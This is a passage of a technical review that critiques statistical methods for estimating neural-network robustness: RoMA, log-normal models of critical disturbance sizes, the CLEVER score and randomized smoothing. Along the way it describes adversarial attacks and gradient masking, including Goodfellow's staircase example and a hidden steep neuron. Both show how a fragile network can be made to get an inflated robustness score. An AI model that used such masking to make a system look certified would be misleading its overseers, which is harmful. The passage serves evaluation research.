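The test may accept a normal fit even when the sample contains a failure. Among 1,000 scores that are normal except for one six standard deviations from the mean, that one score adds only about 0.1 to $A^2$, which has to reach nearly 0.6 for the test to reject. RoMA could therefore report a failure probability of about two in a billion even though one of the 1,000 runs failed. An easy safeguard would be to print the exact binomial interval next to the fitted value, to show what the samples support without the curve.

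Confidence scores also lie between 0 and 1, while a normal distribution is unbounded. This hardly matters in the first example, because both bounds are more than eight standard deviations from the mean. But softmax also transforms the logits nonlinearly, which can make the scores far from normal. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) instead uses the margin between logits, which is close to normal for small disturbances. The network is nearly linear over a small range, so the change in the margin is approximately a weighted sum of many pixel disturbances, and the central limit theorem applies if these are independent enough.

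Suppose a network with two classes has an exactly normal margin (the wrong logit minus the right one) with mean −6 and standard deviation 1. While the margin $s$ is well below zero, the confidence in the wrong label is almost exactly $e^s$, so the logarithms of the sampled scores look normal. But at the threshold confidence of 0.6, the margin is 0.41 and the logarithm of the confidence is −0.51. The fitted curve therefore puts the threshold about 5.5 standard deviations from the mean instead of the true 6.4, which makes the estimated failure probability more than 200 times too high. A typical sampling error in $\lambda$ would change the estimate by roughly another factor of ten in either direction, and RoMA gives no interval to show this.

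The error in this example is on the safe side, but the error from rare exceptions is not, and we cannot tell from the scores which kind is present. RoMA extends a curve fitted mostly to the middle of the distribution, although extreme value theory offers curves meant specifically for tails. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* names multi-level splitting, the method Webb and colleagues used, as the way to get a precise value.

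### Images without an answer

RoMA's averages leave out the images on which it stopped. In the experiment where it completed 90.48% of images, the average failure probability ranged from 0.61% for trucks to 2.89% for cats, with a mean of about 1.6% over the ten classes. The mean over all images would be about 1.5% if the missing images never failed and about 11% if they always failed. The true mean is probably much closer to 1.5%, but the missing images are not a random sample, because RoMA left them out when their scores had an unusual distribution.

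When the method stops, Levy and Katz suggest increasing the sample size or evaluating other images. But a larger sample makes the normality test more sensitive, so an image with slightly non-normal scores becomes more likely to fail it. Evaluating another image does not measure the robustness of the original one.

### The case for accepting the method

Levy and Katz model their approach on how regulators treat jet engines. Engines occasionally fail, so manufacturers measure the mean time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole engine system. A neural network needs a comparable number. For aircraft in wide use, Levy and Katz consider random disturbances, such as a scratched lens or a communication fault, more realistic than an attacker.

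They also compare RoMA with the alternatives. Plain sampling needs too many runs when failures are rare, and exact verification does not scale to large networks. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous inputs more often and then corrects for this with weights, can give very inaccurate estimates when a few samples carry very large weights. Earlier statistical methods assumed that scores were normally distributed without checking. RoMA checks this assumption, does not need access to the network's weights, and processed all 10,000 test images in 37 minutes. These are good reasons to prefer it to an unchecked normal fit, but they do not make its tail estimates reliable.

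In aviation, an estimate may have to reach far into the tail. Levy and Katz cite guidance that an "extremely improbable" failure should have at most a one-in-a-billion probability per operating hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If any single mistake could cause such a failure, the permitted probability per picture would be about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which on a normal curve is 7.5 standard deviations from the mean. A thousand samples usually extend only a little over three standard deviations from the mean. Engineers can relax the requirement with backup systems, but the measured failure rates of 0.6% to 2.9% were still many orders of magnitude too high.

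Later work from the same group does not need a normal curve. In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) check individual answers while the system is running. Their tool disturbs the input at random, counts how often the network repeats its answer, and refers the case to a human expert if the count is below a set limit. They chose the limit using correctly classified images and attacked versions of them, so it may not suit mistakes that differ from those attacks. They considered modelling the distribution of adversarial inputs instead, but wrote that current statistical tools cannot determine it.

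### From single images to classes and text

A regulator would want to know how robust a network is on more than one image. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, ran RoMA on 100 images from each CIFAR-10 class and averaged the scores. They defined robustness here as the probability that a disturbance changes the confidence in the class by less than 0.07. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, for which they used pictures of a single type of airliner.

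They bounded the error of each average with Hoeffding's inequality. For $n$ independent values in a range of width $R$, the chance that the average is off by $t$ or more is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{R^2}\right).$$

With $t$ set to 5 percentage points, they report a chance below 0.16% for ships and even lower chances for the other classes. But they set $R$ to ten standard deviations of the observed scores, while the inequality requires the width of a range that contains every possible value. For a probability, that range is 0 to 1, so $R = 1$. With 100 images, the formula then gives a bound of 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Lowering the bound to 0.16% would take about 1,400 images.

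A margin of 5 points is also more than ten times the difference between the best and worst classes. The inequality accounts only for the choice of images, not for errors in the individual RoMA scores.

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with exact failure rates for the first time. On six small synthetic networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact rates. But these networks failed on 10.6% to 95.4% of inputs, so the comparison tested the middle of the distribution. At a failure rate of 10.6%, counting failures in 1,000 runs would give an estimate with a standard error of about one percentage point, without assuming any curve. The exact method did not finish within 24 hours on five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, for which RoMA estimated failure rates of 0.8% to 2.8%.

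The same paper applies RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained to label sentences as positive or negative. The researchers disturbed each sentence by replacing some of its words with words of similar meaning, creating up to 1,000 variants. The scores were normally distributed for 81.6% of the 1,821 test sentences with one version and 75.1% with the other. The two versions had robustness scores of 97.18% and 96.60%, respectively.

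They also tested typing errors by replacing each character with each of the other letters. On a sample of 500 sentences, the scores were not normal even after the Box–Cox transformation. A sentence has a limited number of possible single-letter errors, so the researchers could compute exact values to compare with RoMA's averages. RoMA gave 94.44% for one version, where the exact value was 94.61%, and 93.94% for the other, where it was 93.84%. They take the match as a sign that the scores may be informative without normality. That is reasonable for comparing models when failures are this common, but the match is weak evidence about failures as rare as one in a million.

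### How robustness varies from image to image

RoMA's randomness comes from the noise added to one image. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Bosman, Berger and colleagues at Leiden University and RWTH Aachen studied randomness from the choice of image instead. They measured each image's critical $\varepsilon$, the largest disturbance size at which a verifier can prove that the network's answer stays the same. This is a worst-case property of a single image, but its value varies across images and so has a distribution.

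The distribution of measured robustness is more informative than the share of images that withstand one fixed disturbance size, because which network looks more robust can depend on the size chosen. At a size of 0.012, one tested network was robust on all the images it classified correctly and another on 93%. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%.

Bosman and colleagues proposed that critical values follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms, or equivalently their Box–Cox transforms with $\lambda = 0$, are normal. If their proposal were true, a developer could verify a few images and predict how many new ones would be vulnerable at any disturbance size. Researchers also use log-normal curves as a baseline for forecasting rare outputs of language models.

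The experiments used 12 ordinary fully connected networks and the first 100 training and 100 test images of MNIST, excluding for each network the images it misclassified. For each remaining image, the search covered a grid of 200 disturbance sizes from 0.001 to 0.399, with a limit of one hour of processor time per query. The search narrows the range by trying two sizes at once. If the verifier proves the larger size safe, the smaller one is safe too, and if it finds a mistake at the smaller size, the larger one also fails. The measurements took 8,132 processor hours in total.

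To check the log-normal curve they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest vertical gap between the measured and the proposed cumulative distributions:

$$K_n = \sqrt{n}\,\max_x |F_n(x) - F(x)|.$$

At the usual 5% level, the test did not reject the log-normal curve for 11 of the 12 networks.

With 100 images, however, the standard test rejects only if the gap exceeds about 13.6 percentage points. If the researchers fit the curve to the same images, the correct limit is about 9 points. With either limit, the test can miss a large error among the few images with very small critical values, where accuracy matters most. If 1% of images are vulnerable to tiny disturbances and the curve predicts none, the gap there is only one point.

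Bosman and colleagues also measured 400 further images for five of the networks, and with these the test did reject the log-normal curve. They attribute the rejection to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when the values lie on a grid. The grid may well contribute, since several per cent of the images can share a single grid value. But a larger sample also lets the test detect smaller deviations, so the simplest explanation is that the distributions are close to log-normal but not exactly log-normal.

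It is an open question why the critical $\varepsilon$ values should be close to log-normal. Bosman and colleagues cite earlier findings that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks are nearly log-normal. In a linear classifier, the critical $\varepsilon$ equals the logit margin divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, so a log-normal gradient size could produce log-normal critical values if the margin varied little or was also log-normal.

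### Other networks and adversarial training

The same paper extends the measurements to convolutional networks, to CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a set of German traffic signs), and to adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately disturbed images. The table counts the networks whose critical values on test images passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It omits networks with any critical values of zero, which made the test invalid because a log-normal variable cannot be zero.

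| Networks | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 11 of 12 | 0 of 4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10, both types | 1 of 2 | 4 of 5 |

Bosman and colleagues conclude that most adversarially trained networks do not follow a log-normal distribution. The MNIST results clearly support this, since seven of the eight networks failed the test. Most of the other networks passed, but this is weak evidence that they are log-normal. For one CIFAR-10 network, the verifier produced results for only 17 test images, so the data could have differed from the fitted curve by around 30 percentage points without the test rejecting the fit. For the adversarially trained traffic-sign networks in the table, the verifier timed out or hit a memory error on at least one query near the critical value for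 about two-thirds of the images or more.

Adversarial training may change the shape of the distribution by pushing many images' critical values towards the disturbance size used in training. When the researchers trained one MNIST network against disturbances of 0.3, its mean critical value on test images rose from 0.073 to 0.290. A curve that fits ordinary networks may not fit networks trained to be robust.

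### What an estimator gains by assuming the curve

In the Leiden master's thesis *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Kielhöfer (2024) tested how useful the log-normal assumption is in practice. The aim was to estimate the 5% quantile of the critical values, the disturbance size that 95% of images withstand.

The distribution-free method sorts the critical values and uses the binomial distribution to find a confidence interval for a quantile. With 1,000 images, about 50 critical values should lie below the 5% quantile, and the number will be between roughly 37 and 63 in 95% of samples. The quantile therefore lies between about the 37th and the 64th smallest value with 95% confidence.

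The other method considers many log-normal curves and weights each by how well it fits the measurements so far. Each curve implies a value for the 5% quantile, so the weights give a probability distribution for that value. This method needed only about 30 images. For one MNIST network, it cut the average computing time about 155-fold, from 9,631 hours to 62, but using fewer images would account for only a 33-fold reduction.

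Kielhöfer repeated the log-normal estimate 100 times for each of three networks, using different images, and compared the resulting intervals with a reference interval from about 1,000 images. The intervals overlapped in 95, 81 and 86 of the 100 runs. These counts include even slight overlaps, and for two of the networks the log-normal method put less than half of its probability inside the reference interval.

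Single runs could be badly misleading. For the most robust of the three networks, the reference interval was 0.017 to 0.025, but the lowest of the 100 estimates was 0.004 to 0.010 and the highest was 0.026 to 0.047. A developer who ran the estimator once per network could easily rank them in the wrong order. The program also discards a new image and stops if that image leaves no possible value with a probability above zero, so the results don't show some of the conflict between the curve and the data.

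Kielhöfer concludes that the assumption is a step in the right direction but too restrictive, and suggests using a mixture of several curves or fitting a normal curve after a transformation. The second suggestion is close to what RoMA does and would raise the same question about the tail. In a sample of 30 images, only one or two are expected to fall below the 5% quantile, and 21% of such samples will have none. The estimate therefore depends mostly on images in the middle of the distribution and on the assumed shape of the curve.

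A developer who needs only a cautious lower limit can avoid fitting a curve by using about twice as many images. The chance that the critical values of 59 independently drawn images all lie above the 5% quantile is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. The smallest critical value is therefore a valid lower limit for the quantile with 95% confidence, for any distribution, as long as the images resemble those the network will process in use.

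## The CLEVER score, which estimates a worst case from random samples

The Leiden measurements took thousands of processor hours because a verifier had to prove each disturbance size safe. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a much faster way to estimate how far an image is from its nearest error. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), works on networks far too large for exact verification. Because it concerns worst-case robustness, it assumes no distribution for the input noise. It does make a distributional assumption about the analyst's own random samples, which it uses to extrapolate to a maximum that none of them reached.

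### From a slope to a safe distance

As with *PROVEN*, let $g(x)$ be the logit margin of the network's answer over one competing class. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for $g$ on some region if

$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y \text{ in the region.}$$

A disturbance $\delta$ can then lower the margin by at most $L\|\delta\|$, so the original class still outscores this competitor as long as $\|\delta\| < g(x_0)/L$. With a margin of 6 and $L = 12$, every disturbance shorter than 0.5 is safe. If there are several competitors, the analyst computes this distance for each and takes the smallest.

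A Lipschitz constant that holds for all possible inputs is usually so large that the safe distance is too small to be useful. Weng and colleagues therefore use a local Lipschitz constant $L$, which only has to hold in a ball of radius $R$ around the image. The safe distance is then $g(x_0)/L$ or $R$, whichever is smaller.

The smallest valid $L$ is the largest gradient norm in the ball. The gradient lists how fast $g$ changes with each pixel, and calculating it at one point takes about as much work as running the network. (ReLU networks have kinks where no gradient exists, but Weng and colleagues prove that the argument still works with one-sided slopes.) Finding the maximum over a ball with thousands of dimensions is much harder. The largest gradient norm in a random sample can't exceed the true maximum, so any error from plain sampling makes $L$ too small and the safe distance too long.

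### Three possible limits for a maximum

Extreme value theory describes the distribution of a sample's maximum. If $Y_1, \ldots, Y_n$ are independent and have the same distribution function $F$, their maximum has the distribution function $F^n$. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if $F^n(a_n y + b_n)$ approaches a limit $G(y)$ as $n$ grows, for some constants $a_n > 0$ and $b_n$, and $G$ is not concentrated on a single value, then $G$ belongs to one of three families.

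| Family | $G(y)$ | Upper end point | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | $\exp\left(-e^{-(y-a)/b}\right)$ | none | normal distribution |
| Fréchet | $\exp\left(-\left(\tfrac{y-a}{b}\right)^{-c}\right)$ for $y > a$ | none | Student's t |
| Reverse Weibull | $\exp\left(-\left(\tfrac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right)$ for $y < a$ | $a$ | uniform distribution |

The uniform case is easy to check. The largest of $n$ uniform draws between 0 and 1 lies below $1 - s/n$ with probability $(1-s/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-s}$. This is a reverse Weibull distribution with $c = 1$ and an end point of 1. (Some forecasts of rare language-model behaviour use the Gumbel family instead.)

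Gradient norms in the ball cannot exceed $L$, so Weng and colleagues choose the family with a finite end point and treat that end point as $L$. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly from the ball and keep the largest gradient norm.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull curve to the 500 maxima and take its end point $\hat a$ as the estimate of $L$.
4. Report $g(x_0)/\hat a$ or $R$, whichever is smaller. The experiments use $R = 5$.

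On a 2017 graphics card, this took about 24 minutes per image and competing class for MobileNet, a compact image network, and 74 minutes for the larger Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores.

### What the end point depends on

The fitted end point is a good estimate of $L$ under four conditions:

- The sampled points are independent.
- The gradient norms have a finite upper end, and their distribution thins out regularly towards it.
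- Each batch is large enough for the limit to describe its maximum.
- The samples reach the steepest parts of the ball.

The points are independent because a computer draws them that way. The finite upper end is also guaranteed, but it does not by itself ensure a reverse Weibull limit. *SCORE* (2026), which applies extreme value theory to the stability of control systems, adds a condition on how the function behaves near its maximum before using this family. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) shows that if a distribution's largest value has positive probability, the maxima have no limit of the required kind.

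ReLU networks have such a jump. An appendix to the CLEVER paper proves that with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values, because the boundaries where neurons switch on or off divide the input space into regions with a constant gradient. With two inputs and three neurons, there are at most seven regions. Deeper ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them either. In practice this may not matter much, since a large network has so many regions that half a million samples look as if they came from a continuous distribution.

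The number of dimensions is a bigger problem. Suppose the gradient norm has a smooth peak at the centre of a $d$-dimensional ball and falls off with the square of the distance. The reverse Weibull limit then has the shape parameter $c = d/2$, the same value that *On the Theoretical Capacity of Evolution Strategies* (2016) derives for a quadratic optimum. If the norm drops by $T$ between the centre and the edge, the best of 1,024 random points typically falls short of the peak by

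$$T \cdot 1024^{-2/d}.$$

That is a thousandth of $T$ in two dimensions but 99.5% of $T$ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, where the best of all 512,000 points still falls short by 99% of $T$.

The fitted curve has to account for the remaining distance to the peak, but with $c = 1{,}536$ it is almost identical to a Gumbel curve, which has no end point. Five hundred maxima are not enough to reliably distinguish this value of $c$ from 30, and with $c = 30$ the estimated end point would cover only about 2% of that distance.

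High-dimensional balls also have nearly all their volume near the surface. With $R = 5$ and 3,072 dimensions, practically every random point is at a distance between 4.9 and 5 from the image, although most of the CIFAR-10 scores are below 1. CLEVER therefore uses gradients at very noisy images to estimate robustness to small disturbances. A bound for the large ball also covers the small one, so this would be valid if the samples had found the true maximum, but no general method finds such maxima efficiently. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) explains why the number of samples needed to locate a global optimum grows exponentially with dimension.

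Without a fitted curve, the samples support a much weaker statement. By the same $3/N$ rule as for failure counts, 512,000 samples show with 95% confidence that the gradient norm exceeds the sampled maximum in at most about six millionths of the ball, but an attacker needs only one point in that region.

### Fit tests and attacks

Weng and colleagues checked the reverse Weibull curves with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level. For ten of the eleven networks, the curve passed the test in at least 98% of cases. The lowest pass rate was 93.3%, for an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, which cap large activations.

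At the 5% level, the test should reject even correct curves about one time in twenty, but for several networks it rejected none, probably because the researchers fitted each curve to the same 500 maxima they then used to test it. More importantly, as with RoMA's normal curve, the test cannot check the fit beyond the samples, where the estimated end point lies.

Attacks provide a more direct check, because any successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, and so on any valid safe distance. The table shows average distances for a randomly chosen target class, using the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong search for small disturbances that cause errors. The last column shows results from an older extreme value method by Wood and Zhang (1996), before Weng and colleagues capped them at 5.

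| Network | Attack | CLEVER | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 9.619 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 37.531 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 2.497 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.647 | 0.299 | not tested |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.595 | 0.466 | not tested |

CLEVER is usually below the attack distance and of a similar size, as a useful lower bound would be. For the bounded-ReLU network, the average score is above the attack distance, so some of the scores must be too high. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, though Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was small. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, this happened for at most 4% of images. A score below the attack distance could still be too high, since a better attack might find a closer error.

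The older method fails in high dimensions because it measures slopes between pairs of random points, and the line between two such points is nearly at right angles to the gradient. For a linear function of 784 pixels with a gradient norm of 1, the steepest of 1,000 random slopes is about 0.12, while CLEVER would get exactly 1 from a single sample. The older method can still suit problems with few dimensions, and *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests it for learning the behaviour of a controlled system from recorded data.

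Comparing the estimate with the true constant is a better test than any attack. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, made this comparison for small networks, finding the true constant by optimising over every neuron's on–off state. On networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, CLEVER's estimate of $L$ was 37% too low, which makes the safe distance 59% too long. The largest sampled gradient was 42% too low, so the fitted curve corrected little of the underestimate. On networks with ten inputs, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high.

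### A staircase in front of the network

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that a network can be fragile and still have almost no gradient to sample. His example first rounds every pixel to one of a fixed number of levels:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

With $c = 255$, this only reduces the image to ordinary 8-bit precision, so the network is about as easy to fool as before. But a staircase function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at the randomly sampled points. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, as if it were constant.

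CLEVER assumes that the network has a Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks because of its jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp that takes up a small share of the step, so that the network meets the condition. If that share is $10^{-11}$, the chance that any pixel in any of 512,000 CIFAR-10 samples lands on a ramp is about 1.6%. The estimate is still wrong because the samples almost always miss the ramps.

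Goodfellow also argues that the condition never holds exactly on a digital computer, where any function that isn't constant changes in small jumps. Rounding can turn the gradient of a saturated neuron into exactly zero. Defences that make gradients useless in this way, on purpose or by accident, are known as gradient masking. They mislead many attacks as well as CLEVER, which gives the user a good score without any warning. He points out that the score only estimates a bound and doesn't guarantee one.

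### The smooth replacement

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. If the network rounds its input, the rounded input $h(x)$ is close to $x$, so a designer can apply the real rounding when running the network but treat its slope as 1 when computing the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had introduced this technique, backward pass differentiable approximation, to attack networks with masked gradients.

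The researchers tested it on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network. For random target classes, the average score was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 after rounding colours from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 after JPEG compression, so neither step made the network look safer. They add that CLEVER avoids saturation in the final softmax by using logits, and that sampling many points helps when masking has flattened the gradient only locally.

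This deals with Goodfellow's staircase if the designer knows it is there. But the resulting score applies to the network behind the rounding step and is not a safe distance for the complete system. Rounding to 3 bits turns a colour value of 31 into 0 and leaves 32 unchanged, so a change of one level can become a change of 32. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing five such values by one level each moves the original image by only 0.009 but moves the rounded image by 0.28, which is more than the score of 0.262.

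The same paper proposes a second-order score for smooth activation functions. The score uses the gradient at the image itself and a bound on how fast the gradient can change nearby. That bound requires the largest curvature in the ball, which the researchers also estimate from random samples and a fitted end point, so the sampling problem now applies to the curvature.

### One neuron that random samples miss

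Sampling can also miss a steep region in a network with no masking at all. Take a CIFAR-10 image and a ball of radius 5, and let $u$ be how far a disturbance goes in one particular direction. Suppose the margin is

$$g = 6 - u - 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 0.6).$$

The gradient norm is 1 until $u$ reaches 0.6, where the margin is still 5.4. The neuron then switches on and the norm jumps to 101, so the margin reaches zero at $u = 0.653$. The nearest error is therefore 0.65 away.

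The length of a random point in the ball is spread across 3,072 dimensions, so $u$ has a standard deviation of 0.09. The probability that $u$ exceeds 0.6, where the steep region begins, is about $1.2 \times 10^{-11}$, and the chance that at least one of 512,000 samples lands there is about six in a million. CLEVER would almost certainly estimate $L$ as 1 and report the maximum score of 5, nearly eight times the true distance. With the correct $L$ of 101, the safe distance would be 0.059, which is valid but very conservative. Hitting the steep region once would take about 80 billion samples, or seven years at the speed measured for MobileNet.

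In a real network, other neurons would make the sampled norms vary. A reverse Weibull curve could fit that variation perfectly and pass every test, but its end point would describe the network with this neuron switched off. The smooth replacement does not help, because the gradient is already correct at every sampled point.

An ordinary attack would expose this error because the margin falls steadily in the harmful direction, so running one alongside CLEVER is a sensible check. *SCORE* proposes replacing uniform sampling with a random walk that tends to move towards higher values. This helps when the values rise on the way to the maximum, but in this example the gradient norm is flat up to the edge of the steep region, so it would not guide the walk there.

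### Bounds that come with a guarantee

In *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) describe CLEVER as scalable and often tight, but without a formal certificate. Among the alternatives they review, Fast-Lip, by many of the same researchers as CLEVER, identifies which neurons can switch on or off within the ball and derives a guaranteed upper bound on the gradient. LipSDP obtains a guaranteed bound by convex optimisation. Jordan and Dimakis's method is exact but limited to small networks.

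A guaranteed upper bound on $L$ errs on the safe side by underestimating the safe distance. It is also not necessarily slower or less accurate than CLEVER. On the handwritten ones and sevens, Fast-Lip's bound was 63% too high and took 0.002 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for CLEVER. A relaxed version of the exact method was 39% too high and took 0.2 seconds. On the ten-input networks, however, both bounds were more than four times the true value, and CLEVER was much closer.

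Guaranteed local bounds have improved since then. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) reports that combining bound propagation with branch and bound gives nearly exact results on somewhat larger networks. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes provable local bounds, which were smaller for a robustly trained network than for an ordinary one. None of these methods is likely to be both fast and tight for every network. Jordan and Dimakis related the difficulty of approximating $L$ to that of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph such that no two nodes in the set are connected, which is one of the hardest problems to approximate.

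Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recommend avoiding the estimate by building networks whose constant is known in advance. If no layer can lengthen the difference between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so its constant is at most 1. One run on an input then certifies that no disturbance shorter than the gap between the top two scores divided by $\sqrt{2}$ can change the answer. A gap of 0.5 guarantees the answer for every disturbance of length up to 0.35. The designer has to impose this limit on the layers during training and also train for large gaps, so the approach cannot certify a network already trained in the ordinary way.

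## Randomized smoothing and the quality of its random noise

A network with a small, known Lipschitz constant is easy to certify, but most networks don't have one. Randomized smoothing gets around this by averaging a network's answers over random noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a disturbance the averaged answer can withstand. Like CLEVER, the method uses random samples to assess worst-case robustness, but its guarantee is proven. The proof requires noise with an exactly known distribution, which the defender generates on a computer.

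### A vote among noisy copies

Start with any classifier $f$, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ gives the answer that $f$ gives most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every number in the input:

$$g(x) = \text{the class } c \text{ with the highest } \Pr\big(f(x+N) = c\big), \qquad N \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is more than one half. Then no disturbance shorter than

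$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer of $g$. If $f$ labels 98% of the noisy copies of a photograph "panda", for example, $R$ is $2.05\,\sigma$. The certificate applies only to $g$, and a much smaller disturbance may still change the answer of $f$.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them in four steps:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
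2. Run $f$ on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Use the exact binomial interval to find a lower bound $p$ on the class's share, with a permitted error probability of 0.001.
4. If $p$ is above one half, report the class and $R$. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a class that won the first vote by luck would also have an inflated share in it.

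This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per image from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of the ImageNet test images and had a certificate of at least 0.5 on 49%. A disturbance of length 0.5 could change 1,000 colour values by about 4 levels out of 255. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. With $\sigma = 1$, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of the images had a certificate of at least 3.

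### Why any base classifier will do

Cohen and colleagues write that the theorem "assumes nothing about $f$". For two classes, they prove it by finding the base classifier for which the certificate would fail at the smallest perturbation.

Let $A$ be the set of inputs that $f$ assigns to the winning class. All we know about $A$ is that it contains a share $p$ of the noisy copies of $x$. If an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The density of the new cloud at a point $z$, divided by the density of the old one, is

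$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x) - \tfrac12\|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio is smallest at points that lie far from $x$ in the direction opposite to $\delta$. The set $A$ therefore loses the most votes if it consists of exactly those points, which means that it lies on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. (This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.) After the move, such a set keeps a share of

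$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Every other set with the same starting share keeps at least as much. The remaining share is above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The worst case is a linear classifier, so no better radius is possible from $p$ alone. The radius is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. The margin is $\Phi^{-1}$ of the winning share, which is zero when the share is one half, and later work showed that it changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance for any base network.

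Actual networks are less fragile than the worst case. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) reports that when Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, the attack succeeded with probability 0.17 at a distance of $1.5R$ and 0.53 at $2R$.

Near the edge of the certified radius, the winning class may have only slightly more than half the votes. A deployed classifier counts a limited number of votes and abstains when the result is close, so an attacker may be able to make it abstain without making it give a wrong answer.

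### The most that 100,000 votes can certify

Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the radius is limited. The lower bound on the share is then

$$p = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} = 0.999931,$$

and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 3.81. The certificate therefore cannot exceed $3.81\,\sigma$, even for a classifier that gives the same answer to every possible input. (Cohen and colleagues round this to $4\sigma$.) A single dissenting vote lowers it to $3.74\,\sigma$.

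More samples help very little because the Gaussian tail falls quickly. The table shows how many unanimous votes are needed at the same error probability, and how long collecting them would take at Cohen and colleagues' speed for CIFAR-10.

| Certified radius | Unanimous votes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| $3\sigma$ | 5,100 | 0.8 seconds |
| $4\sigma$ | 218,000 | 33 seconds |
| $5\sigma$ | 24 million | 1 hour |
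| $6\sigma$ | 7 billion | 12 days |

RoMA can report a result six standard deviations from the mean after a thousand runs because it assumes that the distribution is still normal that far out. Randomized smoothing makes no such assumption, so it needs more samples the further it goes into the tail.

### Noise that the defender adds

In their paper on RoMA, Levy and Katz mistakenly list Cohen and colleagues' method among those that assume normally distributed confidence scores. The method doesn't use confidence scores, since a vote for "panda" counts the same whether the network's confidence is 0.51 or 0.99.

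Suppose a network gives the correct class a confidence of 0.55 on half of the noisy copies and 0.99 on the other half. No Box–Cox transformation can make these two-valued scores normal, so RoMA would stop without an answer. Randomized smoothing would count all 100,000 noisy copies as correct votes and certify a radius of $3.81\,\sigma$.

The normal curve in RoMA is a hypothesis about how a network's scores behave, and the network may not conform to it. The Gaussian in randomized smoothing is a choice made by the defender, who could also have chosen another distribution and proved a different theorem. (SmoothLLM, a defence for language models, takes a similar vote over randomly altered prompts.)

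The certificate also does not assume that real-world disturbances are Gaussian. It covers every disturbance shorter than $R$, whether an attacker or a faulty sensor caused it. But ordinary sensor noise can easily be longer than $R$. In the CIFAR-10 example from Ford and colleagues, a typical noise vector has length 5.54, while smoothing with $\sigma = 1$ and 100,000 votes can certify an $R$ of at most 3.81.

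If the base classifier assigns the winning class to the undisturbed image, the lower bound $p$ is also a lower bound on that classifier's probabilistic robustness under the added noise. An engineer who uses $p$ to predict failures in the field assumes that the real noise is Gaussian with the same $\sigma$.

### A classifier that reads the rounding errors

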